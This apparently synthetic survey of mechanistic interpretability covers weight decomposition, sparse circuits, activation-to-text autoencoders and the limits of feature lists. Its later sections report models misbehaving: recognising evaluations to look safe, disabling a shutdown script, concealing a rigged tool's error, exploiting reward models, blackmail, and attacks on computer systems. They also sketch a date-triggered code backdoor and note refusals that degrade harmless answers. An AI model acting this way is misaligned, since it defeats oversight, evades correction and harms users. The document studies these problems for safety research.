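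Other recent work suggests that transformers track states less generally than the idealised algorithms do. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers stayed accurate on long products of permutations if they could write out intermediate steps. Without these steps, they failed beyond a certain length, which increased with the number of layers. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) presented shuffles as changes to variables in a Python session and found that transformers learned to follow them only when the training data often showed the variables' values. Li's team had supplied the correct order after every shuffle, which ordinary text rarely does.

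*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that, on permutations of five objects, transformers seemed to learn largely separate solutions for different sequence lengths. If so, finding the rule a model uses for sequences of 20 shuffles might tell us little about what the same model does with 30.

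## Methods that describe operations

In the experiments with shuffles and hidden Markov models, researchers knew the correct update rule in advance, so they could check whether the model followed it. Nobody has such a rule for most of what a language model does, so several groups try to extract the rule from the network itself. How much their descriptions explain depends on whether they cover all inputs or only one run, and on whether they describe the original network or a substitute that is easier to interpret.

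### Splitting up the weights

The weights already give the rule for every input, but each matrix performs many computations at once. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into pieces so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Researchers at Apollo Research developed the first version, including Lucius Bushnaq, who also co-wrote the argument that decomposing activations may be doomed.

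In the absolute-value network, for example, the weights into the hidden neurons are (1, −1), which we can split into (1, 0) and (0, −1). At x = 3, we can weaken or remove the second piece without changing the output, because the second neuron is inactive. At x = −2, we can do the same with the first piece. We could also split the weights into two copies of (½, −½), but then we would need both pieces for every input.

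Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set out three requirements for splitting a network's weights into pieces. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each piece should be simple. In their method, every piece took up as much memory as the whole network, and they had to choose in advance how many pieces an input should need.

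Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both problems. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices,

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

where each piece reads one direction V from its input and writes one direction U to its output. For every input, small trained functions estimate each piece's importance g, from 0 (dispensable) to 1 (necessary). The method then multiplies each piece by

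m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A necessary piece keeps its full strength, while a dispensable one gets a random strength. Training minimises the difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces, the change in the network's output when the pieces have these strengths, and a penalty on the importance values.

The random strengths rule out a trivial solution, in which we invent a piece for each training example that produces the right output on that example and call all the others dispensable. This would work perfectly with the others switched off, but we would learn nothing about the network. If the others can be on at any strength, they make the output wrong.

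The three researchers tested the method on toy networks. One network compresses five features into two dimensions, using one column of weights for each feature. The method had room for 20 pieces, but only five matched the columns, and the other 15 were close to zero. When the researchers inserted a layer that passes both dimensions on unchanged, the method used two pieces for it, the fewest that can add up to that layer. A transcoder could keep dividing the same layer into ever narrower features.

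A harder example used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. The method found 100 pieces in the first weight matrix, one for each function, but treated the second matrix as a single block. The earlier method had divided the second matrix into 100 pieces as well. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute the difference to a badly chosen setting, but they hadn't known the right answer for that matrix beforehand. L3D, described in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), defines pieces differently, by reconstructing gradients for individual examples instead of the weights.

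### A whole language model in pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stronger version to an entire small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They set the dispensable pieces to random strengths and also to the most damaging strengths an optimiser could find. This produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which each token needed 205 on average. Giving the method more capacity hardly changed the number of active pieces, whereas transcoders with more capacity found more features.

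Some pieces correspond to operations that no single component performs. Researchers would normally label one of the model's attention heads a "previous-token head" because it mostly attends to the previous token, but the decomposition found a pair of pieces that directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing one of these two pieces sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

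They also traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", which it gives a probability of 0.586. They first searched for the smallest set of pieces that still predicted "her" and found six. Four of these carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. They then repeated the search while also using the optimiser to disrupt the prediction, and needed 150 pieces.

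| Probability of "her" | Six pieces | 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Other pieces switched off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Other pieces at damaging strengths | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

With six pieces, the prediction is more confident than the full model's, which should make us suspicious. These pieces push the model towards "her" but don't suppress the parts of the network that favour other words. The small graph is easy to read and shows two real influences, but it leaves out most of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in much of the earlier work that finds circuits by switching everything else off.

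Their own decomposition is only partly robust. The optimiser did moderate damage in 20 steps, but after 320 steps the output was largely unrelated to the original. Complete robustness may not be desirable, though, because an optimiser can combine many tiny, irrelevant effects into a large one. The researchers don't yet know how much robustness to require. The pieces also reproduce the model imperfectly. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training.

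To test their understanding, the researchers edited one piece by hand. This piece responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and they changed its output so that the model would continue with "o", for a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. The researchers also say they chose an easy case.

The pieces come from the original weights, so each one describes the same operation on every input. But the graph for "her", like the attribution graphs made with transcoders, shows only how strongly one piece influenced another on one prompt. We can't calculate the model's output from it, because it doesn't show how the pieces combine inside each nonlinear neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study this.

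### Training with few connections

Another option is to train a network whose weights are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

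For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, fixing every other node at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer computes two values for each token, one for whether it is an opening quotation mark and one for which kind it is. The table shows these values in round numbers.

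| Token | Is it a quotation mark? | Which kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | 1 | 1 |
| Opening single quote | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value from it. A positive result makes a double quote more likely, and a negative one a single quote. This explanation describes both the states and the rule, and applies to every string in the task.

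Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, it would correctly distinguish two open brackets in 10 tokens, which average 0.2, from one, which averages 0.1. But two open brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

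The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also cause the opposite error in the full model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. They call the averaged value "nesting depth", which is a reasonable label, but nobody could have predicted these errors from it without also knowing that the model takes an average.

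The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to be as efficient. They also don't know how to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short online post, presents the extra computing power as a tradeoff for being certain that the model has no interference weights, the stray connections that make lists of transcoder connections hard to read.

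To learn about existing models, Gao's team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the "which kind?" value in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, that model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second example. The two models therefore seem to share a variable, but they could compute it in different ways.

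### Can we trust the small circuits?

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. Drori invented a task in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough to do this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".

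In another task, sentences mention two people, and the model has to choose the pronoun for the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. On these sentences, a circuit can get the right answer by using the first person's name or by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. The second method fails on sentences where both people have the same gender. The full model still got 81% of those sentences right, but many of the circuits got nearly all of them wrong.

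Some nodes changed their meaning when Drori removed the rest of the network. One node distinguished questions from statements in the small circuit that remained but not in the full model, so a label based on the circuit would have been wrong for the full model.

Drori attributes the circuits' lack of faithfulness to the search method rather than to sparse training. Most of these tests set the removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, and Drori thinks that using averages might have given more faithful, though larger, circuits. The results agree with those for "princess", where six pieces were also enough to predict "her" but failed once the optimiser set the other pieces to damaging strengths. Correct predictions about new inputs are better evidence for a circuit, and the predictions from Gao's bracket circuit held on the full model.

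Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights without choosing a task first. They removed a weight, found the places in a large body of text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function to identify such places. They then restored the weight only at the places the function identified. The function passed only if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

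In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed reliably on new text, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training has a clear advantage, although most of the weights still failed. A passing description has the same limitation as a feature label, since it states when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the computation.

### Turning transformers into programs

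A program is the most familiar way to write down a transition rule. RASP is a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Its "select" operation compares positions, as an attention pattern does, and "aggregate" combines information from the selected positions. Other operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does.

Translating a RASP program into a transformer is easier than translating a transformer into RASP. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a compiler, introduced by David Lindner and colleagues in 2023, that turns any RASP program into a working network. Such networks are useful for testing interpretability methods because we know which program each one runs, but they often have more layers than they need, and their weights don't look like those of trained models. Another approach is to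 restrict training to weights that can be converted back into a program.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, redesigned the transformer. During training, their Discrete Transformer gradually moves from continuous values to definite choices, which makes it possible to fit short formulas to its parts. It did about as well as an earlier method for recurrent networks on the tasks used to test both, and could also handle tasks with continuous intermediate values. The resulting program describes the network it came from, but an ordinary transformer trained on the same task might work differently.

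In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) started with small, ordinary transformers. They proved that any transformer of the GPT-2 type can be written exactly as a program in their version of RASP, provided that a fixed linear function can replace each rescaling step. The program has a variable for every path that information can take through the network. For one layer with four attention heads, that is already 11 variables, and the number grows exponentially with the number of layers. So the program matches the transformer on every input, but it's no easier to read than the weights.

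The researchers then shorten it by removing parts that have little effect on the output and replacing the remaining matrices, where they can, with simple operations such as "find the same token" or "look at the previous position". They accept the result if it gives the same answers as the original model on at least 90% of inputs.

For the task of finding the most common symbol in a string, this kind of program has two lines:

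1. Find the proportion of each symbol in the string so far.
2. Output the symbol with the largest proportion.

For "aab", the proportions are 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b, so the output is a. The program doesn't depend on the length of the string, which explains how a model can handle strings longer than those it saw in training. The researchers also found short programs for copying text and matching brackets.

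They often succeeded with models that worked on longer inputs, but not with models that failed on them. This supports the idea that a model generalises to new lengths when it has learned a short program. But the method also relies on replacing the rescaling steps, which tended to work in the models that generalised. When the method fails, we don't know whether the model has no short program or has one that the method can't find.

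The shortening step also removes parts of a network, so Drori's worries apply here too. Huang and colleagues reduce the risk by comparing the program with the model's own predictions, including its mistakes, instead of with the right answers. But a program that agrees with the model on 90% of test inputs could use a different rule on others.

### Starting from a known algorithm

Researchers can also put the algorithm into the network before training. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) did this for recognising image textures. They distinguish a "generic" interpretation, which fits every network with a particular design, from a "specific" one, which also explains the values of the weights.

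The researchers start with the scattering transform, which compares an image with small wave patterns of different sizes and directions, takes the magnitude of each response, and repeats both steps on the results. Averages over the image then describe its texture. The researchers choose initial weights that carry out exactly these steps, so they initially know what every weight is for.

Real images don't fit the assumptions behind the algorithm perfectly, so they then train the network but limit how far its weights can move:

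‖Θ − Θ₀‖ ≤ R

where Θ₀ contains the initial weights and Θ the trained ones. They proved that, under a stability condition, a bound on the gap between the network's error on its training images and on new ones grows in proportion to R. A small R therefore helps with generalisation as well as interpretation.

The researchers say that the trained network "roughly" keeps the original interpretation. But any improvement from training comes from changes to the weights, which the original algorithm doesn't explain. If a small change to the weights greatly improves accuracy, we still have to find out what that change does. The approach also has to start from a suitable algorithm, and nobody has one for writing an essay or holding a conversation.

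### Proofs as a test of understanding

All these methods need a way to tell whether someone has understood an operation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues introduced a test that measures how much accuracy an explanation can be used to prove and how much work the proof takes. Wu and colleagues used this test to compare explanations of group multiplication.

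Gross's team studied small transformers that find the largest number in a list. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, checking every list takes 64⁴ = 16,777,216 runs. If we know that an attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, we can instead check whether it attends more to the larger number in every pair, which takes at most 64² = 4,096 comparisons. We can then work out how much the rest of the network could change the answer.

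The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. Unlike most tests in interpretability, a proof covers every input in the task and applies to the original network, so a mistaken explanation can't produce a false guarantee.

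The main difficulty is small errors with no pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 effects, each of which can change a score by up to 0.01. A short proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which could change the score by 1. If their signs are random, the total will usually be closer to 0.1. A correct answer that scores 0.5 higher than the alternatives would then nearly always stay ahead, but the short proof couldn't guarantee it. Checking how the effects combine would make the proof longer. In a large model, such errors also build up from layer to layer.

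The test also needs a definition of the right answer for every input. This is easy to give when the task is finding the largest number in a list, but much harder for ordinary text.

### Can we rebuild the parts from their descriptions?

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, proposed a test that doesn't need a right answer. They separate a network's structure, a diagram of parts and connections, from the function that each part computes. An explanation of a part based on its place in the diagram must agree with one based on its function. Somebody who has only the explanation must also be able to reconstruct the function to within a chosen error:

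d(f, f*) ≤ ε

where f is the part's real function, f* is the reconstruction, d measures the difference between them, and ε is the largest error allowed. Calling every part "a mathematical function" would be true, but it would fail this test.

We can apply the test to the output of the absolute-value network, whose label fits both adding the two hidden activations and taking the larger one. Both reconstructions pass if d covers only pairs of activations that real inputs produce, but only addition passes if d also covers pairs like (3, 2). Gauderis and colleagues let the person who wants the explanation choose what d covers, so the test alone doesn't determine how much of the rule an explanation must contain.

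Among explanations that pass, they prefer the shortest. Length is hard to measure, because someone who knows trigonometry needs fewer words to describe the clock algorithm than someone who doesn't. They therefore measure the complexity of the diagram instead, and try to rearrange the network into simpler parts without changing what it computes. They also derive a condition under which a simpler diagram guarantees a shorter explanation.

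The parts fit together in a known way, so correct descriptions of all of them give a correct description of the whole network. But if the descriptions are approximate, errors can build up from one part to the next, as they do in compact proofs, so a small ε for each part doesn't guarantee a small error in the output.

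## What readable states are enough for

Methods that recover operations take a lot of resources, and so far they work best on small networks and narrow tasks. Some jobs don't require these methods. A virus scanner, for example, has to detect malicious programs but doesn't have to show how they work.

*Digging For Data Structures* (Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues, 2008) describes Laika, a system that recognises programs by their data alone. It starts from a memory image, a copy of what a program holds in memory at one moment. Most programs store their data as many objects built from a few templates, such as a list entry with a name and a link to the next entry. Laika first looks for pointers, which are numbers that give locations in memory, because an object usually begins at a location given by a pointer. It then classifies each piece of memory as a pointer, a zero, text or other data, and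 groups objects with similar sequences of these types.

Virus writers often evade ordinary scanners by replacing instructions with equivalent ones. This leaves the data structures unchanged, so ignoring the instructions helped a detector based on Laika. It identified three families of malicious software with over 99% accuracy, compared with 85% for ClamAV, a leading open source scanner.

Laika managed this even though two objects it grouped together had the same type only 68% of the time, on average, across seven test programs. A detector can tolerate such mistakes because it only has to match the overall pattern to that of a known program. But we couldn't use the pattern to predict what an unfamiliar program would do.

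Laika also relies on programmers organising data in standard ways. Nobody organises a trained network's activations this way, so researchers have trained language models to read them.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The first receives the residual stream from one layer and one position of the model under study, and writes a few short passages about it. The second receives only this text and tries to reconstruct the original activations. The researchers score the pair by

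1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and a score of 1 is perfect.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. A copy initially writes nonsense about an activation, because it has never received one in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the first model for texts that helped the second reconstruct the activations, which raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

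This reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two models could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that the information is mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the texts contained information that the activations should hold, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. Results on five such tests improved during training, but sometimes only slightly, as when accuracy on one classification test with Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the whole conversation would probably do well on all five, so the tests are better for comparing autoencoders than for showing that we need them.

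Each text describes what one small part of the state contains on one run, even if its reconstruction score is perfect. In the greatest-common-divisor procedures, the text "twelve, then six" would allow a perfect reconstruction of the pair (12, 6) whether the next step was to find a remainder or to subtract. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their method can't currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model implements. A text may also include things the state doesn't contain, because the model that writes it can add inferences from the activation.

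### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the autoencoders' texts referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with a reply in the original language. They could find this likely cause without knowing how the model chose its language.

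Another case did require information about connections. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this and showed that the model had attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's.

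The auditors also wanted to know whether the model recognised tests without saying so, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. They took texts from 50 random positions in each reply and looked for references to a test. They found such references in more than 5% of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, no reply openly mentioned a test. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions, where the only two positive cases were conversations about designing evaluations. Nobody can directly check what the model took the situation to be, but more realistic prompts generally reduced the rate, as we would expect.

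The texts often include invented details. For a passage on Korean history, one text named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Researchers can check claims about the prompt against the prompt, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, and those are the claims they most need.

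Researchers can still test some of these claims by intervening. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers took the text produced from its activations and replaced "rabbit" and related words with "mouse" and words related to it. They converted both versions of the text back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. This worked roughly half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common new endings. The text had captured something the model used, although the edit didn't give the model a fully coherent new plan.

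### Asking a model about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. In each example, the oracle had to answer a question about a model's instructions, answer a yes-or-no question about a text, or predict the words before or after the activations.

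The researchers then tested the oracles on models that withheld information. One group of models gave hints about a word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For models that followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. An auditor who only needs to know what a model is withholding can use such answers without knowing how the model withholds it.

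*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem with evaluating these systems. An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from the text, as any reader could. The secret-word test is less open to this objection because the word never appears in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. They prefer unprompted descriptions for some purposes, because a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" invites a plausible guess.

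In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can learn to describe its own activations better than another model can. They trained several models to explain features of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how closely the models' descriptions of new features matched existing labels, and how well their descriptions of whole activations predicted where similar activations occur. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

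| Model giving the explanation | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after aligning its activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse than the model itself, but improved a lot after the researchers trained a linear map between the two models' activations. The closely related Llama-3-8B did as well as the model itself. Much of the model's advantage may therefore come from storing information in a similar form, which is a weaker kind of self-knowledge than the paper's title suggests.

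Li, Guo and their co-authors also trained models to predict what an activation patch would do to the output. These predictions are closer to the transition rule, because they concern what would follow from a state the model wasn't in. But a model can learn to make them without giving us a rule we can read.

### Two teams change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) gave several reasons. Sparse autoencoders still had large reconstruction errors, and superposition across layers made features hard to separate. Models also tend to compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Networks designed to be readable showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for leading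 models. Most existing methods also struggled with long chains of reasoning and repeated tool use, which produced many of the behaviours the team cared about. Lewis Smith, who had criticised the strong feature hypothesis a year earlier, was a co-author.

The team kept its probes and steering methods, and still used sparse autoencoders to look for unexpected features, but it now judged methods by how much they helped with measurable tasks. This standard had already changed its view of sparse autoencoders. It had expected probes based on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't.

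Nanda, Engels and colleagues took their main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of runs on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Researchers found a direction for this recognition by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues concluded that "partial understanding sufficed", even though nobody had worked out how the model recognises a test.

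Sometimes the team could explain a model's behaviour from its written reasoning, without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had occasionally disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its reasoning showed confusion about which instruction took priority. When the team told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later, in Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team's main aim had been to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

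This is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so researchers can learn less from its written reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, including attacks by its models on other people's computer systems. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" at a particular moment, and a description of a state may be enough to establish that.

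### The case for full reverse engineering

Many researchers still pursue the older goal. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time, and lists Chris Olah, Lucius Bushnaq and Leo Gao among them.

One argument for continuing is that nobody can predict the uses of a deep theory before it exists. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked how Newton or Darwin could have justified their work by its benefits within ten years, and worried that researchers who must always show a practical benefit will stop attempting this kind of science. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these can greatly reduce the risks from AI even if nobody ever fully understands it. Both views could be right, which would leave the question of how many people should work on each approach.

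*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an online post, argues more specifically that pragmatic researchers take on the extra work of studying a model's internals but keep only the methods that beat simpler ones on some task, whether or not they produce understanding. The post considers natural language autoencoders a failure by both standards, because we can't trace an explanation to a part of the activation and the text may be invented. These flaws are serious in a monitor that has to work unattended, but they matter less in an investigation like the one into the Russian replies, where the texts only had to suggest where to look and the training data provided the evidence.

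Knowing the algorithm is also useful in practice because it can reveal failures we wouldn't expect from a correct label alone, such as the bracket circuit's mistakes on long lists. Knowing it helps most in situations nobody has tried yet, which are also the ones people want guarantees about.

### Can a list of features rule out a problem?

Finding one worrying state can show that a problem exists. Suppressing the direction for recognising tests was enough to show that Sonnet 4.5's results were misleading, whatever else was going on in the model. Showing that a model has no such problem is much harder. Under a plan called enumerative safety, researchers would list all of a model's features and check that none of them is dangerous. For this to give a guarantee, four things would have to be true:

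1. Anything dangerous in the model is represented at some node.
2. The list includes every node.
3. Every label is correct for all inputs, including those that nobody has tried.
4. The rule linking the nodes never turns harmless states into harmful behaviour.

A model may have a dangerous tendency that no node represents, like the chess program's tacit knowledge of how knights move.

Even if a node exists, researchers may not find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for particular biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting reward models. A natural language autoencoder trained just before the middle layer did reveal that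 idea, and it helped AI auditors identify the problem without seeing the training data. But one trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned some of the biases and never the idea of exploiting reward models, so an auditor who looked only at that layer would have missed the main problem.

Labels are another weak point because researchers base them on a sample of texts. A feature that responds only to a rare trigger may never activate in that sample, or may seem to respond to something harmless.

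Finally, suppose that every label is correct and every feature is harmless. A coding model has one node for whether the year is 2028 or later and another for whether the task involves code, each with a value of 0 or 1. It inserts a security flaw if

year + code − 1.5

is positive.

| Task | Year node | Code node | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code in 2027 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Write an essay in 2028 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
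| Write code in 2028 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A safe model could have the same two nodes but give them no influence on this decision, so its result would always be −1.5. The two models would have identical lists of features and behave identically on every test that uses a date before 2028. We would have to read the weights, or think of testing a later date, to tell them apart.

We may not need to know the whole rule. If a model could insert a flaw only after entering some recognisable state, we could watch for that state and ignore the rest. But saying the model always enters that state first is a claim about the rule, and it has to hold for every input. If we remove the state and the behaviour disappears, that supports the claim for the inputs we tested, but the model might still insert a flaw some other way on other inputs.

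Even if researchers knew the rule, they would still have to show that it never leads to harm before they could give a guarantee. Compact proofs have done something comparable only for small networks with well-defined tasks. In an interview excerpted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he didn't see a realistic world in which researchers understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. His doubt applies to reverse engineering as well as to lists of features.

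### Detecting and correcting behaviour

Like most safety measures, a state that drives behaviour can be useful without providing a guarantee. In an experiment described in Anthropic's November 2025 notes, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two options. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised it to 93%.

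The feature is therefore useful for correcting this behaviour, and probably for detecting it. The researchers could have found this out by trial and error, but they had traced part of the mechanism. Features for harm and refusal together reduced certain heads' attention to the correct answer. Knowing this made it easier to choose which feature to use and where to intervene. The remaining 7% of wrong answers may come from other routes or from side effects of the intervention, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't show which.

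A readout can also partly account for what later layers do. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads concepts from a model's middle layers using averaged Jacobians, which describe how small changes in activations affect what comes after them. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. This version was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It is still one fixed linear map for each layer, so it describes a state's typical effect rather than what happens to that state on a particular input.

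The work on Sonnet 4.5 shows why the choice of state needs testing against behaviour. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, but didn't make it blackmail. If the researchers had tried only those vectors, they might have concluded that recognising the test made no difference to the model's behaviour.
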